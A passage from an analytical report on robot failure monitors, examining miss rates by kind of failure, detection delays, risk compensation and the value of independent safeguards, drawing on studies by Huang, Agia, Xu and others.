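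Staging failures is faster than waiting for real ones. An operator could run 29 trials of one dangerous failure in simulation, or with a padded dummy in place of a person. But the result would apply only to that kind of failure, and only to the extent that the staged trials resemble real cases.

### Detection by kind of failure

The surgical tests by Huang and colleagues show that an average can obscure large differences between categories of failure. They sorted 320 failures into four categories and used the same thresholds for all of them.

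| Kind of failure | Failures tested | Caught with wrist camera | Caught with fixed camera |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Losing or not securing the grasp | 90 | 96.7% | 24.4% |
| Wrong position or alignment | 50 | 82.0% | 18.0% |
| Disturbance in the scene | 80 | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Sensing or movement fault | 100 | 99.0% | 55.0% |

With the wrist camera, the detector missed 14 failures. Nine were position errors, although position errors made up only 16% of the failures tested. An operator whose dangerous failures were all position errors should expect a miss rate of around 18%, not the overall 4.4%. The test included only 50 position errors, so the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 31%.

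Alarms for position errors also came late. When the robot failed to align a ring with its post, the alarm came an average of 2.3 seconds after the failure began. After an unusual starting position it took 3.4 seconds, but simulated blood over the camera view set off the alarm in 0.07 seconds. If harm follows within a second, an operator should count a two-second detection as a miss.

These categories describe what went wrong. Huang and colleagues used synthetic tissue and did not rate how much harm each failure might do, so their results cannot show whether the detector misses dangerous failures more often than harmless ones. The results do show that the miss rate for dangerous failures could differ greatly from the average.

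Adding a second camera and counting an alarm from either view raised the detection rate only slightly, from 95.6% to 96.2%. Adding a different kind of score to the fixed camera raised its detection rate more, from 46.2% to 64.1%, with no false alarms in 80 successful runs.

Agia took this approach with failures in which the robot moves consistently but does the wrong thing. His movement-based score caught 44% of them. Adding a vision-language model, which used video to assess whether the task was progressing, raised that to 93%. The model took 14 seconds on average to answer, which Agia accepts because he considers such failures not urgent. That is reasonable if the robot has stalled, but a robot steadily lowering a hot pan onto someone's hand needs to be stopped sooner.

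### Conditions that make the gap serious

Four conditions make it risky not to know β₂:

- The harm is severe and permanent. An operator can learn the miss rate for dropped parts by letting the robot drop some. Observing ten missed dangerous failures at a 10% miss rate would take about 100 dangerous failures, and the ten misses could each injure someone.
- No independent safeguard would stop the harm. The monitor's misses then pass straight through to people or equipment.
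- People or robots take more risk because the monitor exists. A manager might raise a speed limit, let staff work closer to the arm or assign one supervisor to more robots. An engineer might let the policy attempt movements that would otherwise need approval.
- The dangerous failures look normal to the score. Xu and colleagues found that their learned scores sometimes relied more on simple facts such as whether the gripper was open than on the camera images. A failure with the gripper in its usual state could then go unnoticed.

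An alarm's miss rate can rise after installation if conditions change. Rajaprakash and colleagues warn that a threshold calibrated under the original conditions can lead to late or missed warnings when lighting, clutter or instructions change. Anyone on duty will notice a rise in false alarms, but a drop in detection goes unnoticed until someone finds a missed failure.

The next table shows how the second and third conditions change the number of harmful events per year, assuming that every alarm comes in time and that someone or something acts on it.

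| Arrangement | Monitor catches 90% | Monitor catches none |
|---|---:|---:|
| Monitor is the only protection | 2.4 | 24 |
| The same, but extra risk-taking doubles dangerous failures | 4.8 | 48 |
| Monitor plus a separate safeguard that fails 1 time in 1,000 | 0.0024 | 0.024 |
| The same, but 1 dangerous failure in 100 disables both | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Without another safeguard, uncertainty about the miss rate changes the estimate of harm by about 22 events a year. A good second safeguard reduces that difference to about one event in 46 years. In the last row, β₂ hardly matters because nearly all the harm comes from failures that disable both layers at once, such as a fault in a shared power supply or controller. Removing that shared cause would prevent far more harm than improving the monitor.

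If risk-taking doubles and the detector catches nothing, the fleet would have 48 harmful events a year, compared with 24 if it had no monitor and behaviour had not changed.

### When it matters little

An operator can check how much safety depends on the monitor by setting β₂ to 100% and recalculating the harm. If that harm is still acceptable, not knowing β₂ leaves the operator unsure only of how much the monitor helps.

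Some installations pass this check easily. A robot may work in a closed cell whose door cuts the power when it opens, or be too light and slow to injure anyone. The monitor may only select recordings for engineers to review after the shift, when any harm has already happened. If every failure is harmless, a useless detector wastes the 495 minutes a month that the fleet spends on false alarms, and the fleet loses as much time to failures as it would without the detector.

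The planning method of Nguyen and colleagues does not rely on a monitor, because it treats failures as undetectable. Some faults in their simulator, such as a complete power loss or the sudden shutdown of a joint, begin instantly, with no earlier sign for a monitor to detect. Limiting speed also does not require detecting failures. IBF Solutions notes that the robot standard's reduced-speed function caps movement at 250 millimetres a second. An operator who raised the speed because a monitor was in place would be replacing a known protection with one whose miss rate has not been measured.

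The check should also include harm that the monitor itself can cause. A sudden stop may make the robot drop what it is carrying. A supervisor who approaches the robot at every alarm does so 585 times a month, mostly because of false alarms. *Assignment of safety integrity requirements*, a guide for machinery, treats people's exposure to a hazard as a separate risk factor, alongside their chance of avoiding the harm. False alarms can therefore add to the danger, so keeping α low has some safety value even though α does not appear in the hazard equation.

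### A useful extra layer or false assurance

A detector trained only on successes can be useful even with a high miss rate, because it may react to a failure that nobody anticipated. Conventional safeguards detect only what their designers foresaw. A laser scanner, for example, can stop an arm when a person approaches but cannot detect that a bottle is about to slip. Any dangerous failure the detector catches in time is one fewer for the other safeguards to handle.

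The miss rate may well be high. When Xu and colleagues took the best of their scores in each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a balanced accuracy of 74% would mean the detector caught 53% of failures. Preventing half the harm would be a good result for an extra layer of protection, but without other protection the fleet would still have about 11 harmful events a year.

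Critics can reply that the word "guarantee" can lead people to trust the monitor for the wrong reason. Xu and colleagues state clearly that their guarantee is about false positives, but a buyer who hears "guaranteed at the 95% level" may think the alarm catches 95% of failures. The buyer might then remove a barrier or a supervisor that had been preventing harm.

To make their case, supporters would need to compare dangerous events, including near misses, on the same work with and without the monitor. The comparison would have to use the speeds, distances and supervision that people actually choose once the monitor is installed. Supporters would also need to report timely detection separately for each dangerous kind of failure, because an average over mostly harmless failures could hide missed dangerous ones.

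Critics would need to show that operators relax other protections. The reliance experiments described earlier make this plausible, since people paid less attention to a danger when they trusted an alarm's silence. But those experiments did not test people supervising robots whose monitors were calibrated only on successful runs.

On the available evidence, adding such a monitor is reasonable if every other protection stays in place. The objection that it gives false assurance is strongest when it replaces one of them. If relaxing a protection would multiply dangerous failures by k, harm will be less frequent than it was without the monitor only if fewer than 1 in k of those failures still cause harm despite the monitor and the response to its alarms.

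For a change that doubles dangerous failures, the monitor must prevent more than half of them. Five dangerous failures, all stopped in time, would show this with 95% confidence. For a tenfold increase, the monitor would have to stop 29 out of 29. These failures must be of the kinds that occur after the change, so the operator would need to stage them or observe them in a trial with the old protections still working.
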